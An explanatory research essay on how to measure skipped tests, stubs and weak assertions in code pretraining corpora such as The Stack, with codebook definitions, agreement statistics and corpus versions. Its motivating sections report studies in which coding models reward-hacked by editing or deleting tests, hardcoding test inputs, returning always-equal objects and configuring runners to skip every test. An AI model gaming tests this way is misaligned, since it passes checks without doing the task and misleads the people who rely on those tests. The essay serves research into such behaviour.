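# Measuring how often skipped tests, stubs and weakened assertions occur in code pretraining corpora

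## Why count test-weakening code in training data

Test-weakening code lets a program's tests pass while they verify less than they appear to. For example, a programmer might disable a test that keeps failing, leave a placeholder instead of a working function, or loosen a check until almost any result satisfies it. Public repositories contain such code, and developers train AI coding models on enormous copies of these repositories. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how common such code is in any large code corpus.

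The reason to count test-weakening code in pretraining data is that, later in training, models are rewarded for passing tests and sometimes get the reward by tampering with them. If they learned to do this from people, the data should contain examples.

### A test, and three ways to make it pass

A unit test is a small function that runs another piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, explain the idea to biologists as a function that compares an input-output pair and returns true or false. In their own project, a computer model of a roundworm, one test fails unless the worm has exactly 302 neurons. The line that makes the comparison is the assertion. Here is a Python function with a mistake in it, followed by a test that catches the mistake:

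```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year():
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year, but the function returns `True` and the assertion fails. A test runner, the program that finds and runs the tests, will report this one as a failure.

In many projects a server starts the runner automatically. *Continuous Integration* (2024), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes the practice of the same name, in which each team member merges changes into the shared code at least daily and an automated build, including tests, verifies every merge. Many teams accept no change until all the tests pass. A programmer with a failing leap-year test and something else to deliver that afternoon therefore has a motive to make the failure go away.

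The proper repair is to add the century rule. There are cheaper edits. One is to skip the test:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails, look at this later")
def test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year():
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

A test runner passes over a skipped test and reports no failure. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in test framework, includes a sample run that skips all four tests and ends with the line `OK (skipped=4)`.

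Another is to replace the function with a stub:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return False  # TODO
```

This time the test does run, and it passes. The function is now wrong about 2024 and every other leap year. Or the programmer can restore the original function and loosen the assertion:

```python
def test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year():
    assert is_leap(1900) is not None
```

That check accepts the mistaken function, the stub and a correct version. Someone who sees only this version of the file can tell that the check is weak, but would need the file's history to learn that it was once stricter.

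Skipping or weakening a test need not be dishonest. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, part of the manual for a widely used alternative to *unittest*, recommends skipping tests that make sense only on Windows when running elsewhere, or tests that need a database that isn't connected. It offers a second marker, `xfail`, for tests that the programmer expects to fail because a feature does not exist yet or a bug is still open. The manual says the markers let a project deal with such tests "while keeping the test suite green". A count of skips will therefore include many sensible ones. The programmer's motive is rarely clear from the source code, and how to define each pattern is a separate question.

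### What a model takes from such files

A code pretraining corpus is a very large collection of source files, mostly from public repositories, on which developers train a language model before they teach it any particular task. The Stack, which exists in several versions, is a well-known open example. The training task is prediction. Software cuts each file into tokens, short strings such as `assert` or an opening bracket, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

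$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to what the programmer wrote. Whether the programmer should have written it does not enter into the formula.

A model learns from skipped tests just as it does from other code. Suppose that in files with a comment like "known bug, fix later" above a test, one test in ten has a skip marker. A model that fits the corpus well will assign a probability of about 10% to a skip marker at that point, and much less in files without such a comment. The model therefore learns to skip tests in particular contexts, while a single rate for the whole corpus averages over all contexts. That rate is still the natural place to start, since it bounds how much material there is to learn from.

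### Tests as rewards

Developers commonly train a pretrained coding model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt (a "rollout") receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. For code, the reward often comes directly from a test suite.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds such tasks for its Qwen models. The team starts from a GitHub change that resolved a reported issue and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. It then restores the repository to its broken state and asks the model to fix it. A script runs the tests on the result, and the reward depends on whether they pass. The team accepts a task only if the script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. This check excludes a test like the `is not None` one above, which passes either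 way, but it does not guarantee that the tests match the task. Tests from public repositories can therefore reach a model in two ways, as text to imitate in pretraining and later as graders.

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists the known ways to do this in repository tasks: modifying or deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Special-casing means writing code that recognises the tested input and returns the expected answer for it, as in `if year == 1900: return False`. The Qwen Team distinguishes reward hacking, in which the model's own behaviour causes the undeserved pass, from cases where a wrong solution passes because the tests cover too little.

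How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. In an automated review of one Qwen model's rollouts on its training tasks, the team found tampering with the test oracle (the part of a test that fixes the right answer) in 3.69% of rollouts and overfitting to the visible tests in 30.00%. Rollouts with tampering passed 47.29% of the time and those with overfitting 51.62%, compared with the model's average of 59.99%. The model may resort to tampering on tasks it is already failing, so the lower pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that tampering backfires.

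Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by altering the tests of existing benchmarks until they contradicted the written task. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any pass had to be a cheat. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of tasks in one altered set made from real repository bugs, and 2.9% in the matching set of short algorithmic problems. On a second altered set of repository bugs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including wrapping a result in an object that compares equal to anything. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents an environment where they could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files, and recorded explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

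Several of these moves resemble patterns in human-written code. Editing a test until it passes is similar to loosening an assertion, and hardcoding an answer is similar to writing a stub. Even the object that equals everything has a legitimate counterpart in Python's standard library, `ANY`, which is meant for tests where some argument does not matter.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis behind counting test-weakening code in training data is that models may learn to weaken tests from human-written code, rather than by trial and error once they are rewarded for passing tests.

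*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists reasons why a model might hack a given task. The model may have learned the hack by imitating human-written data that demonstrate it, found it by chance during reinforcement learning and been rewarded for it, or learned to hack other tasks and carried the behaviour over. The post calls the first two quite plausible but expects them to account mostly for minor hacks, because people seldom demonstrate sophisticated and dangerous ones. Skipping a test is among the most minor hacks, so it is the kind that imitation could most plausibly explain.

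The two accounts can fit together. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries at least once. If a model tries a hack with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it tries the hack at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at one in a thousand and $n$ at 1,000, that chance is about 63%. With $q$ at one in a million, it is about 0.1%. Pretraining could matter a good deal just by raising $q$ from one in a million to one in a thousand, after which reinforcement learning could strengthen the hack.

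Experiments in which models find hacks during reinforcement learning don't quite show that the hacks came from trial and error alone. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on hackable coding tasks without telling them that hacks existed. The models found many, including changing the test framework's settings so that it skipped every test. But a model that has read public code could easily have seen a test framework configured to skip tests, so the experiment leaves open where the first attempt came from. Gui argues that a different hack, searching a repository's history for the official fix, originated in reinforcement learning, and human examples seem a less likely source for that one anyway.

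*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning data with only about 1.2% cheating examples primed several models to hack during later reinforcement learning. However, another model had written those examples, and they were not pretraining data. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) observed cases where a model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the point where half its rollouts were hacks, so a higher starting rate does not reliably lead to frequent hacking sooner. A count of human examples therefore cannot settle the hypothesis, but models need examples to imitate, and a count would show how common they are.

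### The question, put exactly

The quantity to estimate is a prevalence: the share of a stated set of units that shows a stated pattern. For $N$ units, with $y_i = 1$ if unit $i$ shows the pattern and $0$ if it does not, the prevalence is

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

The frequency of skipped tests is easy to calculate, but the result depends on the unit chosen. An invented corpus of 1,000 files and one million tokens might include 200 test files containing 2,000 test functions. If 30 of those functions, spread across ten files, carry a skip marker and each is 60 tokens long, then skipped tests make up 1.5% of test functions and 0.18% of tokens, and they occur in 5% of test files and 1% of all files. Reports of "5%" and "0.18%" could therefore describe the same data, and readers can't check or compare either figure without knowing its unit.

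The full question is therefore what share of the chosen units in a named version of a named corpus shows a given pattern, and how uncertain that estimate is. The version matters because corpus makers drop files for licence reasons and remove duplicates differently from one version to the next. The estimate has sampling error because nobody will read every file. The program that flags the patterns will also make mistakes, which a larger sample does not correct.

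*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured something related: the fraction of a set of reinforcement learning tasks that reward an incorrect solution. An automated attacker marked 14 tasks as hackable, which would have put the rate at 28.6%. A check against the reference repairs then showed that three of the 14 passed only with the correct fix, so about a fifth of the flagged tasks were detector errors.

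Browsing GitHub does not solve these problems, though a code search for `pytest.mark.skip` can give the impression that skipped tests are everywhere. GitHub says the search tool has not indexed all code, does not support exhaustive search, cannot sort results and returns at most 100 of them. In *Not all results shown*, a 2024 forum thread, a user called Simplifier reported a query for which the site counted 1.9 million matching files but displayed only five pages. That is roughly one file in 19,000, and there is no reason to think the site picks them at random.

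Calculating the rate of skipped tests requires both the number of skipped tests and the total number of tests. Even a perfect list of search matches would supply only the first, because a search for a skip marker doesn't return tests without one. GitHub's search also covers different code from a training corpus. It includes only the default branch of each repository and leaves out generated code and files over 350 KiB, while a corpus has its own exclusions and contains the code as it was when collected.

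## What counts as a skipped test, a stub or a weakened assertion

Annotators, the people who read and label sampled files, will report different rates for the same corpus if they count ambiguous cases differently. For example, if a project marks a test to run only on Windows, one annotator might count it as skipped because it never runs on the project's Linux server, while another might leave it out because nothing is wrong with it. The definitions below settle such cases in advance. They use only what a single file contains, because an annotator may have no other information.

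### Skipped tests

A test counts as skipped if the file contains its body and something in the same file stops that body from running. This leaves out tests that nobody has written yet. For example, the `test.todo` function in Jest, a JavaScript test framework, records the name of a planned test and raises an error if the programmer supplies a body, so a call to it doesn't count.

Most of the ways below to stop a test come from the frameworks' manuals: pytest for Python, JUnit's *Disabling Tests* and *Conditional Test Execution* for Java, and Jest's *Globals* for JavaScript.

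| How the test stops | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional mark | `@pytest.mark.skip`, `@unittest.skip` | `@Disabled`, `@Ignore`, `@Test(enabled=false)` | `test.skip`, `xit`, `xtest` |
| Conditional mark | `@pytest.mark.skipif`, `@unittest.skipUnless` | `@EnabledOnOs`, `@DisabledOnOs` | `(onWindows ? test : test.skip)(...)` |
| Mark on a whole group | `pytestmark = pytest.mark.skip(...)` | `@Disabled` on the class | `describe.skip`, `xdescribe` |
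| Exit from inside the test | `pytest.skip()`, early `return` | `assumeTrue(...)`, early `return` | early `return` |
| Expected failure | `@pytest.mark.xfail`, `@unittest.expectedFailure` | `@ExpectedToFail` (an extension) | `test.failing` |
| Hidden from the runner | renamed to `_test_x`, commented out | `@Test` deleted, commented out | commented out, or another test marked `test.only` |

A test counts as skipped if an unconditional `return` comes before its first assertion. An early `return` is more misleading than a skip marker because the runner reports a pass, whereas `pytest.skip()` would report a skip in the summary. A `test.only` mark makes Jest run only that test in the file. According to Jest's manual, programmers wouldn't usually commit one, but if someone does so in a file of twenty tests, the other nineteen count as skipped.

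Disabled tests are harder to detect when the annotation has been deleted. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, built a tool that finds disabled tests in Java projects, including those that a programmer disabled by removing `@Test`. Because test classes also contain many helper methods that never had the annotation, the tool counts an unannotated method as a disabled test only if an earlier or later version of it was an active test. Someone with only one version of the code can't make this check and has to leave the method undecided.

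Expected failures get a separate label because the test usually runs. By default, pytest lets an `xfail` test either fail or pass without failing the suite, so the test can no longer block a change. With `strict=True`, the suite fails if the test passes, so the test still verifies that the known bug is there. Jest's `test.failing` behaves the same way. A project can also set pytest's default strictness in a configuration file, where an annotator reading the test won't see it. An `xfail` with `run=False` never executes and counts as a skip.

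The Windows-only test is a conditional skip, and so is one that needs an optional library. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (2026) describes conditional skips on macOS as a way to adapt one test suite to several operating systems. A study should report conditional skips separately, since the tests still run somewhere. Annotators should count a skip as conditional unless its condition is a constant, as in `skipif(True)`. An example in pytest's manual skips a test case on Python 3.0 or later, so the case never runs on any current version of Python. It still counts as a conditional skip, because annotators can't be expected to know the history of every condition.

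A test written before its feature counts as an unconditional skip if it carries an unconditional skip mark. Writing tests first is a respectable practice called test-driven development, which Sarma and colleagues describe. Kim and colleagues quote a comment in the data-processing system Flink that a test will be activated once the web interface can retrieve log files. A flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, also counts if somebody has disabled it, even with a link to an issue. The link is evidence about motive, which needs a separate label.

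### Stubs

A stub has a placeholder body where working code is expected. The placeholder is the easier part to identify. In Python it may be `pass`, `...`, a constant that ignores the arguments, or `raise NotImplementedError`. In Java it may be `return null;` or a thrown `UnsupportedOperationException`, and in JavaScript it may be empty braces or a thrown error that reads "not implemented".

Whether a function should contain working code depends on its context. A `TODO` comment is good evidence that it should, as is a docstring that describes a calculation or a caller in the same file that uses the result. Without such evidence, a very short body may be correct. A clean-up method with nothing to clean up can consist of `pass`, and the `add` method of an immutable Java list should throw an exception.

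Abstract methods are not stubs, because the language leaves the body to a subclass. Java interfaces and Python methods marked `@abstractmethod` are easy to recognise. Some Python base classes instead raise `NotImplementedError` in methods that subclasses should override. If a subclass in the same file overrides the method, the annotator can rule out a stub. Otherwise, the override may be in another file or may not exist.

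Python's `.pyi` files are called stub files, but they hold type information for checking tools, and their function bodies are `...` by design. A study should exclude them by file extension before manual review. Testers also use "stub" for a test double, a simple stand-in that replaces a real component during a test, such as a fake clock whose `now()` always returns zero. Test doubles don't count either, because nobody expects them to do the real component's work.

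A teaching exercise with `# YOUR CODE HERE` in an empty function counts as a stub because the student is expected to write working code there, though it is plainly not evasive. Annotators should record exercises separately, because a popular course may have thousands of copies on GitHub.

Stubs need two separate labels, raising and silent. A raising stub throws a "not implemented" error, so it fails any ordinary test that calls it and helps a suite to pass only if no such test runs. A silent stub returns a constant, which can satisfy a test, as `return False` satisfied the leap-year test for 1900. Only silent stubs resemble a model hardcoding an answer.

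### Weak assertions

*Weak Test Assertion*, an entry in a personal online catalogue of faults in AI-written code, suggests a useful question about any assertion: what concrete change to the program would make it fail? Its main example is a test meant to check that a user can see the dashboard, which passes on any page containing the word "dashboard" or "welcome". On a typical website, the text in the menus and footers would be enough to make it pass.

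The entry then calls an assertion weak if one can think of a broken program that would still pass. This is too broad, because it covers any check on a single input. For example, `assert is_leap(1900) == False` is a good assertion, but a function that returns `False` for every year passes it.

Annotators should count an assertion as weak if it would accept nearly every result of the expected type that the call could return for the given input. Comparing `is_leap(1900)` with `False` is not weak, because it rejects one of the two possible answers, but checking that the answer `is not None` is weak, because it accepts both. Checking only that a result has the right type, or that a list is not empty, is usually weak too. `assertTrue(result)` is exact if `result` is a Boolean and weak if it is an object, and the annotator may need to look in another file to find out which.

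A test function counts as weak only if all its assertions are weak. Programmers often check that a result exists before they compare its contents, and the first check doesn't weaken the second. A test with no assertions gets a separate label because it can still catch a crash. Some published figures combine weak assertions with missing ones. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files made by AI coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit signs of a check. An annotator using these labels would probably report a much lower rate of weak assertions from the same changes, since many of them may contain no assertions.

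Numerical tolerance is a case where loosening a check can correct it. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, and in Python `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison with 0.3 fails although the program is fine. The usual remedy accepts a result $r$ close enough to the expected value $e$. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) gives the condition as

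$$|r - e| < a + b\,|e|,$$

where $a$ is the absolute tolerance and $b$ the relative tolerance.

The right tolerance depends on how much the results of correct programs vary, which the source code doesn't record. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested small numerical programs for graphics processors, some deliberately broken. A tolerance chosen with hindsight, to catch as many faults as possible without a false alarm on the correct runs, caught 52 of 53. A developer wouldn't have that hindsight, but the result shows that a check with a tolerance can be strong. As a crude rule, annotators can call an assertion weak if the expected value isn't zero but the assertion would accept zero. With an expected value of 0.3 and no relative tolerance, an absolute tolerance of 0.5 is weak and one of 0.001 is not. The rule will miss tolerances that are too large but still reject zero.

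A smoke test checks only that a program starts and returns something. *Weak Test Assertion* exempts such a test if its name states this limited aim, as `test_dashboard_does_not_crash` does. It is simpler to count the assertion as weak and record separately that the test is a smoke test. Otherwise, renaming tests could change the measured rate.

The last hard case is a strong assertion that may never run:

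```python
def test_order_total():
    result = place_order(cart)
    if result.ready:
        assert result.total == 42
```

If `result.ready` is always false, this test checks only that the code doesn't crash. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, found assertions that never run by executing the tests, which an annotator reading a corpus file usually cannot do. The annotator can't tell from the text whether the assertion runs unless the condition is a constant such as `if False:`.

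### A snapshot shows weak assertions, not weakened ones

The definitions so far cover weak assertions, although the behaviour that matters most in a coding model is weakening assertions. Weak assertions have to serve as a proxy for that behaviour, for the following reasons.

1. An assertion is weakened if a later version accepts every result that the earlier version accepted, and some others as well. Writing $A$ and $B$ for the two sets of accepted results, $A \subsetneq B$. This is a relation between two versions.
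2. A snapshot contains one version of each file.
3. The same version can result from different histories. A programmer may have loosened `assert is_leap(1900) == False` to `is not None`, or may have written `is not None` on the first day and never touched it again.
4. Any calculation on the snapshot gives the same answer for both histories.

A snapshot can therefore yield the rate of weak assertions but not the rate of weakened ones, which may be lower or higher. Suppose 40 of 1,000 assertions in a snapshot are weak. Programmers may have written all 40 that way and never loosened any of the 1,000. Or they may have loosened all 40, along with 30 others that went from ten decimal places to six and are still strong. The weakened share is 0% in the first case and 7% in the second, but the weak share is 4% in both.

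The first premise also excludes an edit that looks like cheating, in which a programmer changes the expected value to match a wrong answer, as in `assert is_leap(1900) == True`. The new check is wrong but as strict as the old one, so researchers who want to count such edits need another category for them.

The problem mostly doesn't affect skipped tests and stubs, because they are defined by the code as it stands. A snapshot can show that a test is skipped, but not whether it ever ran.

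One might reply that programmers leave traces. A file may contain this:

```python
def test_cart_total():
    # assert total(cart) == 41.97
    assert total(cart) > 0
```

In many cases, the commented-out first line probably used to run, and somebody replaced it when it failed. A study should count these cases. But the line may equally be a check that the programmer meant to add later. Kim and colleagues warn that some commented-out code is only a template for future work, and they excluded commented-out assertions from their study.

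A more serious problem is that a snapshot doesn't show how often a weakening leaves a trace. Version control keeps the old line, so a tidy programmer deletes it from the file. If $t$ is the share of assertions with a genuine trace of weakening and $r$ is the share of weakenings that leave one, the rate of weakening is $t/r$. With $t$ at 0.1%, the rate is 0.2% if half of all weakenings leave a trace and 5% if only one in fifty does. The traces are also biased evidence of motive, because programmers who want to hide an edit are presumably the least likely to leave the old check next to the new one. So $t$ is only a lower bound on the rate of weakening, and a better estimate requires comparing versions.

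### Form and intent

Even the full history would not show why somebody loosened a check. *FlakyFix* (2023) sorted repairs of flaky tests by the kind of change and placed 197 tests in a category for altered assertions. One change covered by the sorting rule is a switch from exact equality to a less strict comparison of structured data. If the old assertion checked for more than the program was ever meant to guarantee, loosening it was the correct repair.

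Skips, too, can be either acceptable or bad practice. *PSASpotter* (2026), a tool that finds platform-specific calls in Python, treats five skip and expected-failure decorators as defensive programming, while Test Smell Catalog's *Ignored Test* lists a disabled flaky test as an example of bad practice. Both classifications are reasonable, since the tool looks for code that copes with different platforms and the catalogue entry is about tests that nobody runs. A corpus study therefore needs to report one rate for the syntactic pattern and another for the cases that annotators judge evasive.

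"Evasive" also needs a definition, because the measured share depends heavily on it. Kim and colleagues classified the reasons for 327 disabled tests. The largest group, 133 tests (41%), was disabled to hide test failures. But in 81 of those, the developers were working on the bug at the time, and another 42 were flaky. Only seven were failures that the developers did not intend to fix. The evasive share of these skips is therefore 41% if "evasive" means hiding any failure, and 2% if it means hiding one for good.

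The codebook uses a definition close to the narrow end. A pattern is evasive if it hides a failure in behaviour that the code is already supposed to have, and the file gives no sign of a plan to repair it. The flaky test with an issue link and the test that waits for a feature are therefore not evasive. An issue link is only evidence of a plan, however. Kim and colleagues sampled 141 tests that stayed disabled and found that 68% remained disabled even after developers had resolved the related issues.

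JetBrains' *JUnit test annotated with '@Ignore'/'@Disabled'* describes an automatic code check that can limit its reports to disabled tests with no stated reason. This is a fair way to find suspicious cases, but annotators still have to read the cases, because a missing reason may just mean that the programmer was in a hurry, and a stated reason may be no more than "fails, look at this later". The annotators also have less information than Kim and colleagues, who consulted commit messages and bug reports and still could not find a reason for 32 of the 327 tests.

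Annotators will therefore be unable to decide many cases, so the evasive rate should be reported as a range. Suppose they find 60 skipped tests among 2,000 test functions and judge 9 evasive, 24 innocent and 27 undecidable. The syntactic rate is 3%. The evasive rate lies between 0.45% (9 in 2,000), if none of the undecidable cases are evasive, and 1.8% (36 in 2,000), if all of them are. Leaving out the undecidable cases would give a single number, but only by assuming that programmers who explain themselves have the same motives as those who don't.

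### A codebook and a check on agreement

The rulings above reduce to eight labels in the codebook, the written instructions that annotators follow. One function can have more than one label.

| Label | Assign it when | Do not assign it to |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional skip | a mark, comment or early return always stops a test whose body is present | `test.todo` |
| Conditional skip | the test runs only if a stated condition holds | `skipif(True)`, which is unconditional |
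| Expected failure | the test runs, and a mark lets it fail without failing the suite | `xfail(run=False)`, which is a skip |
| Silent stub | a placeholder returns normally where working code is expected | test doubles, `.pyi` files, methods with nothing to do |
| Raising stub | a placeholder raises a "not implemented" error where working code is expected | abstract methods |
| Weak assertion | the test has at least one assertion, and each accepts nearly any result of the expected type | a null check followed by an exact comparison |
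| No assertion | neither the test nor any helper function it calls contains an assertion | a test whose helper is in another file, which is undecidable |
| Undecidable from this file | a label depends on a specific fact that the file lacks | cases that are merely difficult |

Annotators who use the last label should have to write down the missing fact, or they will overuse the label when they are tired. For example, pytest lets programmers define a skip marker in one file, with a name of their choice, and import it into another, so the second file may show only `@minversion` above a test. The annotator would then write "need the definition of `minversion`". In the next pass, the annotators mark each flagged case as evasive, not evasive or undecidable.

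To find out whether the instructions work, two people label the same functions without consulting each other. Their raw agreement will look impressive whatever they do, because most functions show no pattern at all. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Here is an invented result for 200 test functions:

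| | Second annotator: skipped | Second annotator: not skipped |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: skipped | 12 | 6 |
| First annotator: not skipped | 2 | 180 |

The two annotators agree on 192 of the 200 functions, so $p_o = 0.96$. The first labels 9% of the functions "skipped" and the second 7%. By chance, both would say "skipped" with probability $0.09 \times 0.07$ and both "not skipped" with probability $0.91 \times 0.93$, which gives $p_e \approx 0.853$. Kappa is then $(0.96 - 0.853)/(1 - 0.853)$, or about 0.73. If half of the functions had been skipped, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. Because kappa depends on how rare the pattern is, a study should publish the whole table along with it.

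Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.7, which they call substantial. Their annotators classified tests by the reason for disabling them and could consult the project's records, so the figure measures agreement on intent with that extra context. Agreement on intent from a single file is likely to be lower. Agreement on form should be higher, and if it isn't, the codebook needs another ruling. Kappa measures only consistency, so it can be high even when annotators share a misunderstanding.

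### Choosing the unit

The labels apply to functions, but a study can also report prevalence by file, repository or token. The prevalence changes with the unit, as it did for the 30 skip markers in the earlier example. The unit can even change which of two patterns looks more common, because occurrences cluster and one is enough to mark a whole file or repository.

An invented corpus of ten repositories has 100 test files, ten test functions in each file and a million tokens altogether. Four files in one repository each have one `pytestmark` line that skips all ten tests in the file. Twenty other tests, each in a different file, have only weak assertions and are spread over eight repositories. Every test function is 80 tokens long.

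| Unit | Total | With a skipped test | With a weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 10 | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) |
| Test files | 100 | 4 (4%) | 20 (20%) |
| Test functions | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) |
| Tokens | 1,000,000 | 3,200 (0.32%) | 1,600 (0.16%) |

Skipped tests are twice as common as weak ones when counted by function, but one-fifth as common when counted by file. Both comparisons are correct. If a pattern affects each test function independently with probability $p$, a file with $m$ test functions has at least one case with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. For $p = 2\%$ and $m = 10$, that is about 18%, close to the 20% of files that have weak tests. For skips, at $p = 4\%$, it would be 34%, but the actual share is 4% because the skipped tests are all in files where every test is skipped. For a repository with 100 test functions and $p = 2\%$, the probability is 87%, so a rate by repository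 reflects the size of repositories as much as the habits of programmers.

The test function is the best main unit for skips and weak assertions because it is what a programmer skips or weakens. If the numerator includes commented-out tests, the denominator has to include them too. Stubs need a different denominator, the functions outside the tests, so the sum of a stub rate and a skip rate would have no clear meaning. Counting files is also useful because corpus builders generally keep or drop whole files. Token counts come closest to what a model trains on, but a study needs to state which tokens it counted. For example, the 3,200 tokens above include the bodies of the skipped tests, while the four lines that skip them might come to fifty tokens.

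## What The Stack contains after licence filtering and deduplication

The Stack is a natural choice of sampling frame (the list of units from which a researcher draws a sample) for counting test-weakening code because it is public and its construction is documented. But the name covers several different lists, and the rate of test-weakening code can differ between them.

### Three versions, four lists

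BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, made the first two versions of The Stack. For v1, described in *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), BigCode took 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. It copied 137.36 million of these repositories between November 2021 and June 2022. Some of the others no longer existed or had become private. The copied repositories held 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were distinct.

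Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built v2 from the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, as it stood on 6 September 2023. The dataset's web page, BigCode's *the-stack-v2*, lists 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million repositories. The dataset holds only file identifiers, so researchers have to fetch the contents from the archive. Bulk downloads require an agreement with Software Heritage and the French research institute Inria.

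Hugging Face released v3 in July 2026. For this version it returned to crawling GitHub directly, finishing on 7 August 2025. The crawler skipped forks (users' copies of other people's repositories) with fewer than five stars, the GitHub bookmarks that usually serve as a measure of popularity. The full release keeps all near-duplicates and labels each with its cluster number, according to its page, *The Stack v3*. For the training release, Hugging Face kept one file per cluster and then applied quality filters.

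| | v1 | v2 | v3, full release | v3, training release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | GitHub, 2021–22 | Software Heritage, September 2023 | GitHub, to August 2025 | same crawl |
| Repositories | 137 million, before licence filtering | 104 million | 224 million | 173 million |
| Size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Licences | permissive only | permissive or none found | permissive or none found | permissive or none found |
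| What it stores | files | file identifiers | a file list per repository, and each unique file once | whole repositories with contents |
| Near-duplicates | in one release, removed in another | in one release, removed in another | kept, with cluster numbers | one file per cluster |

Even within the full release of v3, "all files" has more than one meaning, so a study has to choose which one to use as its denominator. The file lists have 43.9 billion entries, but 28.3 billion of these have no contents in the release, mostly because the file was binary, too large or in no recognised programming language. (Hugging Face calls these entries "stubs", but they are unrelated to stubbed functions.) The remaining 15.6 billion entries include duplicates. If 50 repositories contain an identical test file, it appears 50 times among the entries but its contents are stored only once.

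BigCode's page lists about 900 billion training tokens for The Stack v2, while Hugging Face's page for the v3 training release lists about 550 billion for v2. The two figures probably describe different selections of the data. Lozhkov and colleagues report 525.5 billion tokens for code in 17 common programming languages and related documentation, 775.48 billion for all 619 languages, and 913.23 billion with sources such as discussions and encyclopedia articles included. A rate per token could therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 depending on which total is used as the denominator.

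Every version is a snapshot, so none can directly show that somebody weakened an assertion. However, the data that Lozhkov and colleagues used to train their StarCoder2 models included 19.54 billion tokens of pull requests, which are proposed edits to a repository with reviewers' comments. The team kept only those that reviewers had approved or project members had merged. They make up about 2% of the unique tokens for the largest model and could include edits that replace a strict check with a weak one. The v3 release has no pull requests, but it records the exact version of each repository that the crawler took, so a researcher could look up a sampled file's history on GitHub if the repository is still there.

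### How a licence spreads through a repository

A permissive licence, such as MIT, lets others reuse code with few conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Most source files don't state a licence, so corpus makers have to infer one from nearby files.

For v3, Hugging Face first selects files whose names suggest legal text, such as `LICENSE`, `COPYING` or `README`, and uses a program called ScanCode to look for known licences in them. Each licence then applies to everything in the same directory and the directories below it. A source file covered by several licence files receives all their licences. Hugging Face keeps a source file if it has at least one permissive licence and no conflicting non-permissive one, or if ScanCode found no licence.

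Suppose a small project has copied somebody else's library into a `vendor` directory:

```
LICENSE                    (MIT)
tests/test_app.py
vendor/LICENSE             (GPL)
vendor/tests/test_lib.py
```

v3's rule keeps `test_app.py`, which receives only the MIT licence, and removes `test_lib.py`, which receives both licences. In v2, a licence recorded in GH Archive for the whole repository took precedence, so an MIT entry for this project would have kept both tests. But 96.93% of repositories had no licence recorded there, and for those Lozhkov and colleagues used ScanCode in much the same way as v3 does. In v1, a repository counted as permissive only if all its detected licences were permissive, so the GPL file would probably have excluded both tests unless another, permissive repository contained identical copies.

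The treatment of files with no licence affects much more code. Kocetkov and colleagues found no licence in 81.91% of the repositories they copied, and v1 left these out. Of 106.91 million unique Python files, 23.58 million (22%) passed the licence filter. For Java, 43.01 million of 279.16 million (15%) passed. Versions from v2 onwards include unlicensed files. People who never choose a licence may well be students or hobbyists more often than people who do, and their testing habits may differ. Rates from v1 and v3 could therefore differ even if nobody's habits had changed between 2022 and 2025.

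Researchers can test this explanation by calculating separate rates for permissive and unlicensed files, because v3 labels every file as one or the other. The rate for permissive files would approximate what v1's rule would give on newer code.

Licence labelling is also error-prone. After their experiments, Kocetkov and colleagues found that they had classed several weak copyleft licences, including the MPL and LGPL, as permissive. They put the error at less than 0.5% of the Python data and removed the files from later releases. They also warn that a developer may have copied a copyleft file into a permissive project, in which case the detector cannot identify it. The exact release number belongs with any published rate, since BigCode also removes repositories at their owners' request.

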